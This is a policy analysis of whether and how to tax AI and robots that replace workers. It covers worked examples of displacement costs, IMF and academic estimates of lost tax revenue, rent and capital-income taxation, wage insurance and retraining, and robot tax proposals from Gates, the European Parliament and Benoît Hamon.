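A tax bias towards machines does not make every replacement wasteful. If an AI service costs 50,000 a year and can do the job of a worker who costs 60,000, the firm saves 10,000 by replacing her. This example assumes that the price of the service equals the value of the resources needed to provide it.

If she moves to another job where her work is worth 60,000, society gains 10,000, because it uses 50,000 of resources on the AI service and gets 60,000 of additional work from her. Her new employer pays the same 20,000 in tax on her wage, so the state loses no tax revenue.

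Suppose instead that she cannot find another job and that her free time is worth 15,000 a year to her, perhaps because she can look after her children. Society now spends 50,000 to free up time worth 15,000, a loss of 35,000. The firm still gains 10,000, but the state loses 20,000 in tax, and she loses 25,000, which is her 40,000 in take-home pay minus the value of her free time. Unemployment benefits would move some of her loss to taxpayers without reducing the total.

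A robot tax of 20,000 would equal the tax on her wage, so it might seem neutral. It would raise the cost of the AI service from 50,000 to 70,000, and the firm would keep her whether both were taxed or neither was. If the service cost only 30,000, the same tax would raise its cost to 50,000, and the firm would replace her either way.

| Cost of AI service | What she does next | Effect on society of replacing her | Firm's decision with a robot tax of 20,000 |
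|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Work worth 60,000 | Gain of 10,000 | Keeps her |
| 50,000 | Stays idle | Loss of 35,000 | Keeps her |
| 30,000 | Work worth 60,000 | Gain of 30,000 | Replaces her |
| 30,000 | Stays idle | Loss of 15,000 | Replaces her |

Barhoumi and colleagues call a robot tax "blunt" without defining the word. One useful reading is that the tax is based on the machine, even though the harm depends on what happens to the worker it replaces. No single rate can stop wasteful replacements without also stopping useful ones where the machine costs the same. A charge owed only while the firm's former worker was unemployed could separate the two cases, but it would also make firms more reluctant to hire people who might struggle to find another job.

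A blunt tax that stops every replacement can still be better than no tax. When the service costs 50,000, the tax is better if more than about 22% of the workers would stay idle after being replaced. When the service costs 30,000, that share has to exceed two thirds, and the tax has to exceed 30,000 to have any effect. Cheaper AI therefore weakens the case for the tax unless it also leaves many more people without work. These figures assume that idle workers stay idle all year. If a worker found a job after six months, the loss in her first year would be much smaller.

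### The IMF's support for immediate deduction

In October 2026, the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* supported combining an immediate deduction with a tax on economic rents. This reform would leave the normal return on machines untaxed at the firm level, while wages would still bear income tax and social contributions. That seems hard to reconcile with Georgieva's advice, in the same month, that tax systems should not excessively favour automation.

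Lawder reports that the usual taxes on company profits make capital 15% to 20% more expensive on average, partly because firms cannot fully recover their investment costs through deductions. If investors need a return of 5%, a machine then has to earn 5.75% to 6% to be worth buying. This is why the IMF favours the reform, which it estimates could increase the long-run stock of capital by 6.4% in advanced economies and 8.2% in low-income developing ones, and raise output by 2.1% to 2.7%.

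The same figures imply that typical corporate taxes take 13% to 17% of the return on an investment that just breaks even, well below the OECD average of 35.1% for taxes on labour. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different countries and the first leaves out investors' personal taxes. But it suggests that machines are already taxed less than work in many countries, and the reform would widen the gap.

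The reform does make taxes more neutral between kinds of investment. If firms could deduct every investment immediately, software and computer hardware would lose the tax advantage over buildings that Brollo and colleagues criticised. The IMF's 2026 position is therefore compatible with this part of the 2024 paper, although the reform would equalise treatment by lowering taxes on buildings, not by raising them on software.

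Whether the reform also favours machines over workers depends on what displaced workers do next. If the worker in the example moves to an equally valuable job, she pays the same tax there, so the tax on wages does not cause a wasteful replacement. The price of machines also includes the tax on the wages of the people who design and build them. The problem arises when the displaced worker stays idle, because replacing her saves the firm the tax on her wages but saves society nothing. Cheaper machines make such replacements more common.

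Taxes on investors could narrow the gap. Barhoumi and colleagues recommended stronger taxes on individuals' capital income, which shareholders would still owe after the firm had deducted the cost of its machine. But in the United States, the average tax on shareholders' returns has been only about 15%, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, partly because most shares are in funds and accounts that owe no further tax. The reform would also need to end or limit the deduction for interest.

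Immediate deduction alone does not fit the aim of avoiding a bias towards automation. It fits better if the government uses revenue from the tax on rents to lower taxes on wages. The IMF has some reason to want this, since Lawder reports that the *Fiscal Monitor* also warned that badly designed employment taxes can discourage people from entering the workforce.

### Lower payroll taxes, fewer incentives or a robot tax

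A cut in payroll taxes can prevent wasteful replacements while still allowing useful ones. Suppose the government cuts the tax on the worker's job by 12,000, and her take-home pay stays at 40,000. She now costs 48,000, so the firm no longer wants to replace her with the 50,000 AI service. The firm would still pay no more than 50,000 to keep her, so another employer with work for her worth 60,000 can outbid it. She then moves to the better job, and the firm buys the service. Under the robot tax, the firm would pay up to 70,000 to keep her and could outbid the other employer.

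The drawback is that a country with a million such workers would lose 12 billion of the 20 billion it collects from their wages, mostly on jobs that were not about to be automated. Katz suggested subsidising the employment of workers at particular risk from automation, which would cost less but require the government to identify them. It could use broad occupational categories or low pay as a rough guide, and nobody would have to classify machines.

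Governments could raise money by reducing investment incentives, as South Korea did in 2017 when it cut a tax credit for automation equipment. But firms would also buy fewer machines that help workers, and those that rent AI from abroad would be little affected. Ending the deduction for interest may be the safest first step, because it would remove a subsidy for investments that would not be worthwhile if there were no taxes.

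Acemoglu and colleagues compared several reforms to the US tax system of 2000. Each would have cost the government as much as the capital tax cuts it actually made by the mid-2010s.

| Reform | Rise in employment | Rise in output | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on capital, as enacted | 1.01% | 2.38% | $162,851 |
| Lower taxes on labour | 3.56% | 2.83% | $45,954 |
| Lower taxes on capital, with an automation tax | 2.43% | 2.55% | $67,316 |
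| Lower taxes on labour, higher taxes on capital | 5.06% | 2.83% | $32,378 |

The automation tax makes a cut in capital taxes more effective at creating jobs, but lower taxes on labour do better even without an automation tax. The figures depend on the disputed elasticity, and the model has no economic rents, so it cannot test the reform the IMF favours. The model also assumes that the automation tax falls on exactly the right tasks, which no real tax authority could ensure. Zwick noted that consultants already help American firms relabel parts of buildings as equipment to claim faster deductions, and he expected an automation tax to create work for accountants too.

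In the discussion of the paper, Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought. If the tax proved unworkable, he said, governments could still reduce subsidies for capital and cut payroll taxes. This supports the IMF economists' preference for changing existing taxes over adding a robot tax, although he wanted higher taxes on capital than the *Fiscal Monitor* reform implies.

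The remaining argument for a robot tax is that ending tax breaks for machines may be politically difficult. Congress made the full deduction permanent in 2025, so the United States may be a country where an automation tax is the second-best option under the model. But if Congress will not give up a tax break for machines, it is unlikely to impose a new tax on them.

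## Lost tax revenue and the taxes the IMF prefers

Even if a government ended every tax break for machines, it would still lose revenue when a displaced worker could not find another job. Barhoumi and colleagues expect such losses and want governments to replace the revenue by taxing economic rents and individuals' capital income, with better enforcement and international cooperation. How well this would work depends on who receives the money that firms used to spend on wages.

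### Where a displaced worker's wage goes

Suppose an AI service replaces the worker who cost her employer 60,000 a year, including 20,000 in tax. The provider charges 30,000 a year, which just covers its costs, and the tax rate on profits is 25%. The table leaves out any tax that the provider and its staff pay.

| What happens | Extra tax on the firm's profit | Effect on the state's revenue |
|---|---|---|
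| She stays out of work and the firm keeps the saving | 7,500 | Loses 12,500 |
| She stays out of work and competition forces the firm to pass the saving on in lower prices | 0 | Loses up to 20,000 |
| She stays out of work and a foreign vendor charges 55,000 for the service | 1,250 | Loses 18,750 |
| She finds an equally well-paid job and the firm keeps the saving | 7,500 | Gains 7,500 |

When prices fall, the state probably loses less than the full 20,000. Customers spend the money they save on other things, and the businesses that sell those things pay tax on their profits and wages.

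If the service still costs 30,000 to provide, the foreign vendor makes a profit of 25,000, and its home government collects 6,250 at the same 25% rate. The two governments together receive 7,500, the same total as when the firm keeps the whole saving, but only 1,250 of it goes to the country where the worker lost her job.

If the replaced worker finds an equally good job, the state loses no tax revenue from her and collects more from the firm's higher profit. Total revenue can therefore hold up even if some replaced workers stay unemployed. When firms buy a service for 30,000 and keep the saving, revenue falls only if more than 37.5% of replaced workers stay unemployed. When they buy from the foreign vendor at 55,000, the threshold is about 6%.

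### Estimates of the loss

Revenue can also grow more slowly than the economy without any unemployment. Bastani and colleagues estimate this effect for the European Union using a model in which everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work. Taxes take 37.0% of labour income in the EU and 19.6% of capital income, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. The gap ranges from 7 points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia.

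In the main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12%, but labour's share of it falls by about 4.5 points. Multiplying that fall by the tax gap gives a revenue loss of 0.79% of value added, a measure of output close to GDP. Public services also become slightly more expensive relative to other goods because wages rise and they employ many people. In total, the government's deficit grows by 0.87% of value added.

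The government still collects more money than before. The deficit grows because people want more health care and education as they get richer, and tax revenue does not keep up. If the government kept the quantity of these services at today's level, the deficit would shrink by 1.54% of value added. These services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but the public would want them to grow by 11.3%.

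A modest rise in existing taxes could close this gap. Capital income would be about 53% of value added after the automation, so raising its tax rate by about 1.7 points would bring in the missing 0.87%, provided that firms did not invest less. Closing the gap is harder if foreigners own the new machines. Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit can then grow even if public services do not, because income that firms pay to foreign owners escapes the country's consumption tax and possibly its capital tax.

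Models that include unemployment give much larger losses. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate an average OECD country under six scenarios. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and up to 15% lower in the least favourable. The maximum loss rises to 28% when they include fairly modest support for displaced workers.

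The Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* describes a low-impact scenario from this research, which assumes that AI displaces 12% of workers, including translators, junior software developers and paralegals. Even so, the overall effect on the budget is close to zero, because domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains.

The worst case, a loss of 15% of all tax revenue, is much more serious. Personal income tax and social contributions each provide about a quarter of tax revenue in OECD countries, so this loss would equal about 30% of what they raise together. Ieong and colleagues stress that their results are not predictions. They work with the Windfall Trust, which helped design the IMF workshop's scenarios, so their model is not an independent check on the workshop's concerns.

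In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, RAND simulated US federal revenue, including a case in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce. It found that higher profits from AI would not fully make up for the lost labour taxes unless Congress raised corporate tax rates significantly. Losing high-income jobs would reduce revenue disproportionately. If companies sold AI at cost, falling prices and lower profits could reduce revenue further.

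Dynan and colleagues reach a more optimistic result for US federal debt, which official projections show rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. In their most disruptive scenario, AI raises productivity growth by 1 percentage point a year. Unemployment rises by 2 points, the share of people in the labour force falls by 4 points, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. Debt is still lower than projected, by 49% of GDP.

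Debt would be lower by 94% of GDP if the richest fifth received the gains as a mixture of wages and capital income. The difference arises because Dynan and colleagues assume an average tax rate of 25.9% on the mixture but only 15% on capital income alone. The government therefore loses almost half of the potential improvement in its debt because capital is taxed lightly.

Much of this improvement also depends on Congress letting federal spending grow more slowly than the economy. In a milder scenario where debt falls by 39% of GDP, slower spending growth accounts for 30 points and higher revenue relative to GDP for only 2. Dynan and colleagues doubt that this restraint would last, because Congress has historically kept much of its spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. They also leave out the revenue lost when displaced workers' wages turn into profits.

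Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which labour earns very little, and calculate the most that labour taxes could raise. If labour's share of output is s, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax wage, the maximum revenue as a share of output is:

s / (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, labour taxes could raise at most 50% of output when labour earns two thirds of it, 29% when labour earns one third, and 9.5% when labour earns one tenth. US governments currently collect about 25% of GDP in tax. Labour taxes could not raise that share at any rate if labour earned one tenth of output. If labour earned one third, raising the maximum of 29% would take a tax rate of 86%. But output might be so much larger by then that labour taxes would raise more money than they do today.

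### Evidence on jobs so far

These estimates describe what AI might do to employment, but there is little sign so far of displacement on that scale. In January 2026, Korinek and Lockwood wrote in *The future of tax policy* that the evidence was unclear but that disappointing US job figures might be related to AI. Georgieva still saw no apparent impact on the job market in October.

In the first eleven months of 2026, US employers blamed AI for job cuts equal to less than 0.1% of the country's labour force of roughly 170 million. Dynan and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI keeps 3 million Americans out of work at any given time. They note that this is more than the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs the country lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007.

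The count of job cuts could miss much of AI's effect because it leaves out jobs that employers never filled and firms that lost customers to automated rivals. The IMF found that employers' demand for workers fell in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. That is a reason not to dismiss the risk, but it does not show that total employment or tax revenue has fallen.

This uncertainty is a reason to prefer taxes that would be worth having whether or not AI displaces many people. A tax on rents raises money from any very profitable company, while a robot tax raises little if firms replace few workers. Tax reforms also take years, and Ieong and colleagues warn that governments that wait for mass displacement may be left with drastic options such as austerity, capital controls or default.

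### Taxing economic rents

If firms can deduct investment immediately, a profit tax falls only on rent, which is profit above the normal return. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and the normal return is 5%. A firm that invests 100 and receives 105 a year later pays no net tax in present value.

If the investment returns 130 instead, the firm pays 32.50 in tax next year, worth 30.95 today. The deduction saved it 25 at the start, so the tax costs it 5.95 overall. The 130 is worth 123.81 today, so the rent is 23.81, and the tax takes a quarter of it.

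The table compares this with an ordinary profit tax, under which the firm deducts the 100 a year later, and with a fixed robot tax of 6.25, also due after a year. All amounts are in today's value.

| Tax | Cost to the firm if the investment returns 105 | Cost to the firm if it returns 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on profits, immediate deduction | 0 | 5.95 |
| 25% on profits, deduction after a year | 1.19 | 7.14 |
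| Robot tax of 6.25 | 5.95, so the firm does not invest | 5.95 |

A robot tax can raise as much from a very profitable machine as a tax on rents does, but it also stops firms from buying a machine that would only just have paid for itself. This is the clearest argument for the IMF economists' preference for taxing rents when a government only wants revenue.

In practice, it is difficult to tell rent from a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each invest 100 in AI. Nine fail completely and one receives 1,050 a year later. Together they invested 1,000 and earned a normal return of 5%, so there is no rent to tax. If the state pays every company 25% of its investment in cash at the start, it pays out 250. A year later it collects 25% of the 1,050, or 262.50, which is worth 250 at the start when discounted at 5%.

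But if the nine failed companies have no profits to deduct the investment from, they never get their 25. The state then collects a net 225 from a group of companies that together earned no rent, and investors have less reason to fund the next ten. A special tax on unusually high profits has the same weakness if it taxes the winner without compensating the losers.

Some rents come from things nobody can produce more of. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and certain unique datasets. A government can still misjudge whether the supply of something is fixed. The known deposits of rare earths used in computer hardware are fixed today, but companies may find more if they invest in exploration, and a heavy tax would discourage that investment.

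Korinek and Lockwood also consider a government that cannot distinguish rents from normal returns and must tax both at the same rate. If it cannot raise consumption taxes further, the best tax rate on capital is higher when rents make up a larger share of capital income and when fewer people own the source of those rents. This gives some support to ordinary capital taxes if AI companies earn large rents that tax authorities cannot identify.

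A tax on rents would have to be very high to replace all the lost revenue in the worker's case. The firm gains 30,000 when it replaces her with the cheaper service, so the state would need a tax rate of 67% to recover the 20,000 it lost. When the foreign vendor charges 55,000, the firm gains only 5,000, and even a rate of 100% would leave the state 15,000 short.

### When the rents are abroad

Barhoumi and colleagues' doubts about corporate taxes apply most strongly to countries that mainly buy AI services, where there may be few rents to tax. The vendor that sells the service for 55,000 earns most of the gain, and a government can usually tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a sufficient presence in the country.

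Even a vendor with a local subsidiary can move its profit elsewhere. Suppose the subsidiary earns the 25,000 profit on the service but pays a licence fee of 24,000 to a sister company that owns the software and is based in a low-tax country. Only 1,000 of taxable profit remains, and the local government collects 250 instead of 6,250. Tax authorities can challenge the fee, but if the software is unique, they may find few comparable licences to judge it against. The largest digital multinationals already pay tax at rates well below the OECD average of 20.2%, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

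Barhoumi and colleagues recommend that countries cooperate on the principles of taxation, particularly to benefit emerging and developing economies. They do not address the hardest question, how countries should divide the right to tax AI profits. A global minimum tax would reduce the reward for moving profits to low-tax countries, but it would not by itself entitle the countries where the customers are to tax those profits. The Financial Times cites President Donald Trump's rejection of an OECD-brokered minimum tax as a sign that an international response would be hard.

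A robot tax has an advantage here because the domestic firm owes it. Suppose the firm must pay 20,000 a year in robot tax if it replaces the worker with the foreign service. It will then buy the service only if the vendor charges less than 40,000. The vendor can accept such a price because the service costs it 30,000 to provide. If it does, the state recovers the tax it lost on the worker's wages. If the vendor refuses to cut its price, the firm keeps the worker and she goes on paying 20,000 in tax.

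In this example, the charge would do little harm to the country's economy. Even if the worker could have found an equally good job, keeping her in the old one costs the country only 5,000, the difference between the 60,000 it costs to employ her and the 55,000 the vendor charges. The premise that other taxes raise revenue better than a robot tax is therefore weakest for countries that buy AI from a few very profitable foreign companies.

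This argument fails if vendors compete and already sell the service for close to 30,000. They then have no spare profit to give up, so the charge falls on the domestic firm and its customers. The government would still have to identify which uses of AI replace workers. A tax on all AI services would avoid this, but it would also fall on services that help workers.

A country can also share in foreign rents by owning part of the companies that earn them. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy shares in AI companies. The return would rise automatically if AI became very profitable. But the government has to find the money first, and Dynan and colleagues point out that a fund that borrows to buy shares is making a leveraged bet. Share prices may also already reflect the profits investors expect, in which case the country pays for those profits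 in advance.

### Taxing capital income at the individual level

Barhoumi and colleagues want stronger taxes on individuals' capital income. They do not explain why, but the reason may be that a company can move its profits abroad more easily than most of its shareholders can move abroad. France, for example, can tax a French resident's dividends from an American AI company wherever the company reports its profit.

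Suppose the firm that saved 30,000 pays out the 22,500 left after profit tax, and its shareholders owe 25% on their dividends. They pay 5,625, which reduces the state's loss from 12,500 to 6,875. If the firm keeps the money, the shareholders owe nothing until they sell their shares. If most shareholders live abroad, another country collects most of the tax.

A personal tax on investment returns may also discourage investment at home less than a tax on companies does. A firm that can raise money abroad does not need domestic savers to fund its machines. If the tax leads French savers to save less, a French factory can sell shares to German investors instead. A tax on the factory's profits would reduce the return to investors from both countries.

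The tax needs safeguards because owners can often choose the form and timing of their income. Someone who owns a consulting firm may leave profits in the company instead of paying herself a salary, and an investor may move abroad just before selling shares. In the United States, an investor owes no tax on a rise in the value of her shares until she sells them. If she dies first, her heirs owe tax only on later gains. If her shares rose from $100,000 to $1 million during her lifetime, the $900,000 gain goes untaxed.

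Because of these rules, Dynan and colleagues assume an effective tax rate of only 9% on capital gains for the richest fifth of Americans, a third of that group's average tax rate. They cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in income tax between 2023 and 2025. They also cite the tax scholar Zachary Liscow, who argues that existing taxes reach most of the economic income of the rich. Liscow would raise rates and end the exemption at death instead of creating a new kind of tax. His proposal is similar to the IMF economists' approach.

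Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax consumption, because a tax on capital income penalises people who delay spending. Suppose someone saves 1,000 at 5% interest. After 20 years she has 2,653 without tax, but only 2,088 if she pays 25% on each year's interest. The tax reduces what she can buy by 21% after 20 years and by 38% after 40. A 25% consumption tax reduces what she can buy by 20% whenever she spends the money.

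They prove that in their model a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax and leave everyone at least as well off. A constant consumption tax also reaches wealth that people already own when the tax begins, because they pay the tax when they spend that wealth. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5%, compared with 31% for a tax on all personal income.

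People on low incomes spend more of what they earn, so a consumption tax on its own takes a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood respond that the government can return some of the money in equal payments to everyone, or tax each person's annual spending at progressive rates. But if evasion or administrative problems limit consumption tax rates, some tax on capital income is also desirable in their model. They note that other economists, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

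Korinek and Lockwood oppose a robot tax in today's economy for much the same reason that they oppose taxing the normal return. Their objection to taxing the normal return therefore weakens the IMF economists' preferred alternative, but it does not strengthen the case for a robot tax. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into his and Lockwood's Brookings article.

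Another approach is to have more people earn capital income. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes this alongside other ways to respond when generative AI displaces workers. If workers owned more shares, dividends would replace some of their lost wages. Workers with few savings would need help to buy enough shares to make a difference.

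### What better enforcement can add

Barhoumi and colleagues also want tax authorities to use AI to improve compliance, for example by comparing tax returns with bank records and choosing which returns to audit. They do not estimate how much this would raise. Dynan and colleagues lower their assumed US tax rate on AI-related capital income from 19% to 15% to allow for evasion, which roughly implies that ending evasion completely would raise about a quarter more from this income.

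Enforcement cannot recover tax that nobody owes. An investor whose gains go untaxed at death has not broken the law, and a company that moves its profits abroad may not have either. Companies and wealthy people can also use AI to find legal ways to avoid tax.

The countries that most need better tax enforcement may be the least able to achieve it. Barhoumi and colleagues expect governments with strong tax administrations and digital systems to be better at capturing rents and supporting workers. A government with weaker systems may not be able to collect enough from a tax on rents or individuals' capital income to replace its payroll taxes, which employers can deduct from wages before paying staff.

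### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance is one of the measures that the IMF economists prefer to slowing automation. Dynan and colleagues describe how it worked in the United States under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. Workers aged 50 or over who took a worse-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, so someone whose pay fell from 50,000 to 34,000 would receive 8,000 a year. The programme's authorisation has lapsed, and it does not cover anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

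Dynan and colleagues cite research in which this insurance substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. A study that followed workers for longer found no notable difference in their earnings, despite the concern that they would settle for poor jobs because the state tops up their pay.

Wage insurance doesn't help people who find no job. Unemployment benefits do, but in the United States they usually replace only about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Longer benefits would give people more time to train for another occupation, although research finds that people search harder for work as their benefits run out.

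Support meant only for workers displaced by AI would have the same identification problem as a robot tax. An official would have to decide whether each applicant lost her job because of AI, a recession or the loss of a customer. A government can avoid this by covering everyone who is laid off, as unemployment insurance generally does, but that costs more. It could instead cover workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs or shrinking occupations, whether or not AI was the cause.

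Anthropic has proposed increasing support in stages, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. The proposal starts with wage insurance and capital accounts, expands unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches recession levels, and adds universal payments and new tax bases only if it rises to unprecedented levels. This order resembles the IMF economists' advice, but an AI company has an obvious interest in delaying new taxes. Dynan and colleagues calculate that universal payments of $15,000 a year to every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

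Retraining has a more mixed record than wage insurance. Dynan and colleagues cite a review that found few cases where US government programmes produced large, lasting gains in earnings. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for industries with strong local demand do much better. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average on training and employment services, so its past results may not show what a well-funded system could achieve.

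Some workers will find it much harder to change occupation than others. Ten years after American telephone companies replaced their operators with mechanical switches, those operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Dynan and colleagues report that people in jobs highly exposed to AI are, on average, better placed to adapt than other workers. But millions would still struggle, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

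Barhoumi and colleagues suggest public investment in work that is harder to automate, which could create jobs for displaced workers. But the workshop participants doubted that retraining would help if AI took over the new jobs too, and the results of Trade Adjustment Assistance give this doubt some support. The program's training and other support raised annual earnings, but the effect faded by the end of a decade, possibly because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

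Faster change would reduce the value of retraining even if the courses were good. Suppose a course costs 20,000 and raises a worker's pay by 4,000 a year. If the new skill stays useful for ten years, she earns an extra 40,000. If AI takes over that work after three years, she earns an extra 12,000, less than the course cost.

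## Robot tax proposals from 2017 to 2025

People had debated robot taxes for nine years when the IMF economists advised against them in April 2026. No country had introduced a general robot tax in that time, and few advocates had specified a rate or defined what counts as a robot. South Korea passed the measure that newspapers most often call a robot tax, but it only reduced a subsidy.

### Bill Gates's interview

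Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known proposal in a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz (Delaney, 2017). Asked about taxing factory robots to pay for retraining, he replied that a worker who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays income tax and social security tax. If a robot did the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level".

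Bill Gates gave no tax rate beyond the comparison with workers and did not define a robot. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, understood him to mean that either the robot's owners or its makers would pay the tax.

Taxes on labour in the United States average about 30% of labour costs, so a firm might owe $15,000 a year on a robot that replaced this worker. If the robot cost $40,000 a year to own and run, the tax would be 37.5% of its cost, about ten times the highest rate that Costinot and Werning's formula produced. The tax would turn the firm's $10,000 annual saving from replacing the worker into a $5,000 loss, so the firm would keep her.

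That outcome would defeat part of Gates's purpose. He wanted machines to free people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs, and the tax to help pay for those jobs. If the firm doesn't buy the robot, no workers are freed and the tax raises no money. Even if the firm does buy it, the $15,000 covers less than a third of a care job that costs $50,000. The state would get another $15,000 back in tax on the care worker's wage, but would still have to find $20,000 elsewhere.

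Gates also wanted to slow automation. He expected machines to take over warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at roughly the same time, within 20 years. He argued that governments should be willing to delay this somewhat while they learned which programmes helped workers and the worst-hit communities. He preferred a tax to banning some kinds of automation.

The interview led Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, to explore a robot tax for the city, according to Fortune (2017). San Francisco did not introduce one.

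### The argument among economists

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's argument "profoundly misguided" (Yoon, 2017, *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*). In a newspaper column in March 2017, Summers asked why a government should single out robots when airport check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labour.

Summers also imagined 50 people who could build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them from building the robots, and society would lose the extra output. In a passage that WARC quotes, he thought it better to produce as much as possible and then redistribute it than to reduce total output.

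Summers's argument is strongest if the redistribution happens. The later models that support a robot tax assume that governments cannot fully compensate displaced workers.

Other critics doubted that automation was destroying jobs at all. Bessen and Cianciolo (2017), in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, pointed to occupations that had grown despite automation, such as bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and still needed tellers for other work. An automated occupation grows in this way only if lower costs create enough extra demand and people still do much of the job.

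*Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes a more cautious objection that Robert Seamans of New York University made in 2017. Seamans agreed that more automation would require governments to rethink taxes, education and retraining. But based on the data then available, he thought a robot tax would lower investment and growth. He thought the tax would also reduce hiring and slow wage growth where robots helped workers.

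Yale economist and Nobel laureate Robert Shiller partly supported Gates in March 2017. He acknowledged that "robot" was hard to define for tax purposes and that robots raised productivity. But he argued that people who cannot find work lose their place in society as well as their income, and that this also harms their communities. Employers have no reason to consider these losses when they automate. Shiller therefore favoured a moderate, possibly temporary tax during the transition, and suggested spending the revenue on wage insurance.

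Barhoumi and colleagues also recommend wage insurance, so they disagree with Shiller less about what displaced workers need than about how to fund it. Shiller's argument about the value of work is harder to answer with a different tax. If having a job matters to people beyond the pay, cash benefits do not fully make up for losing one, though retraining might if it leads to a new job.

Gates made a similar point when he renewed his proposal in August 2026. According to Pringle, Gates accused his critics of ignoring the value of work to individuals and society, and wrote that a richer economy could afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. Gates thus concedes that the tax would reduce output, though how much depends on the rate.

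### The European Parliament and the Delvaux report

European politicians had begun discussing the idea before Gates's interview. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on legal rules for robots. Most of it covered other subjects, such as who should pay when a robot causes damage.

One paragraph suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, "for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions". Parltrack's *Activities of Jean-Marie CAVADA related to 2015/2103(INL)* reproduces the wording. Fortune (2016) described a duty for firms to declare what they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people.

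To calculate that saving, a firm would have had to decide which workers it would otherwise have employed. A car maker might compare a welding robot with the welders it replaced last year, but after ten years and several new models there would be no obvious number of welders to compare it with.

By January 2017, the employment paragraphs in the committee's version no longer mentioned the reporting duty. That version, the European Parliament's *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), instead stated that the Parliament "should" examine a tax on a robot's work or a fee for using and maintaining a robot. The money would support and retrain people who had lost jobs to robots. This passage set no rate and was in a recital, an opening clause that gives reasons for a resolution. A separate paragraph called for a debate on whether tax and social security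 systems could last and on the possible introduction of a basic income.

Members debated the text on 15 February, two days before Quartz published Gates's interview. *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), the European Parliament's record of the debate, records objections to a robot tax. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister, warned that it would "kill innovation" and drive robot engineers abroad, leaving Europeans to use robots without making them. Michał Boni, a Polish member, thought it was the wrong time for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers through the transition.

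Carlos Moedas, the European commissioner for research, cited a 2015 study by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, which found that companies that used robots intensively were less likely to move production to low-cost regions. If robots keep a factory in Europe, taxing them could eliminate the jobs of people who work alongside them. But the companies that bought robots may have had other reasons to stay, so the comparison does not show how many factories a tax would drive away.

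Delvaux argued that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. She said the Parliament should therefore prepare for several outcomes and study how to pay for a basic income if work became scarce.

The Parliament adopted the resolution the next day without the robot tax. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Delvaux blamed a coalition of liberal and conservative groups for refusing to consider the possible harm to jobs, according to EU Reporter (2017). Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reported that the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry, welcomed the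 decision because it believed a robot tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment.

The vote mattered less than either side suggested, because members had rejected a proposal to examine a tax and the European Commission did not have to follow the resolution. Every member state's government would also have had to agree to an EU-wide tax.

### Benoît Hamon's presidential campaign

Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate in the French presidential election of 2017, went further and promised a social contribution on robots. According to Renaissance Numérique (2022), he argued that when a machine replaces a worker, most of the wealth it creates goes to shareholders, so the state should charge social contributions on that wealth and use them to fund measures such as a universal income.

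It was unclear whether Hamon meant to tax the profit from each machine or to charge a fixed sum per robot. A fixed sum would have been easier to calculate, since tax authorities would not have had to work out how much of a firm's profit came from each machine. But it would have discouraged investment more.

Hamon wanted the money to pay for training, help create as many jobs as automation destroyed, and fund part of the universal income. Firms that added staff as they automated would have been exempt.

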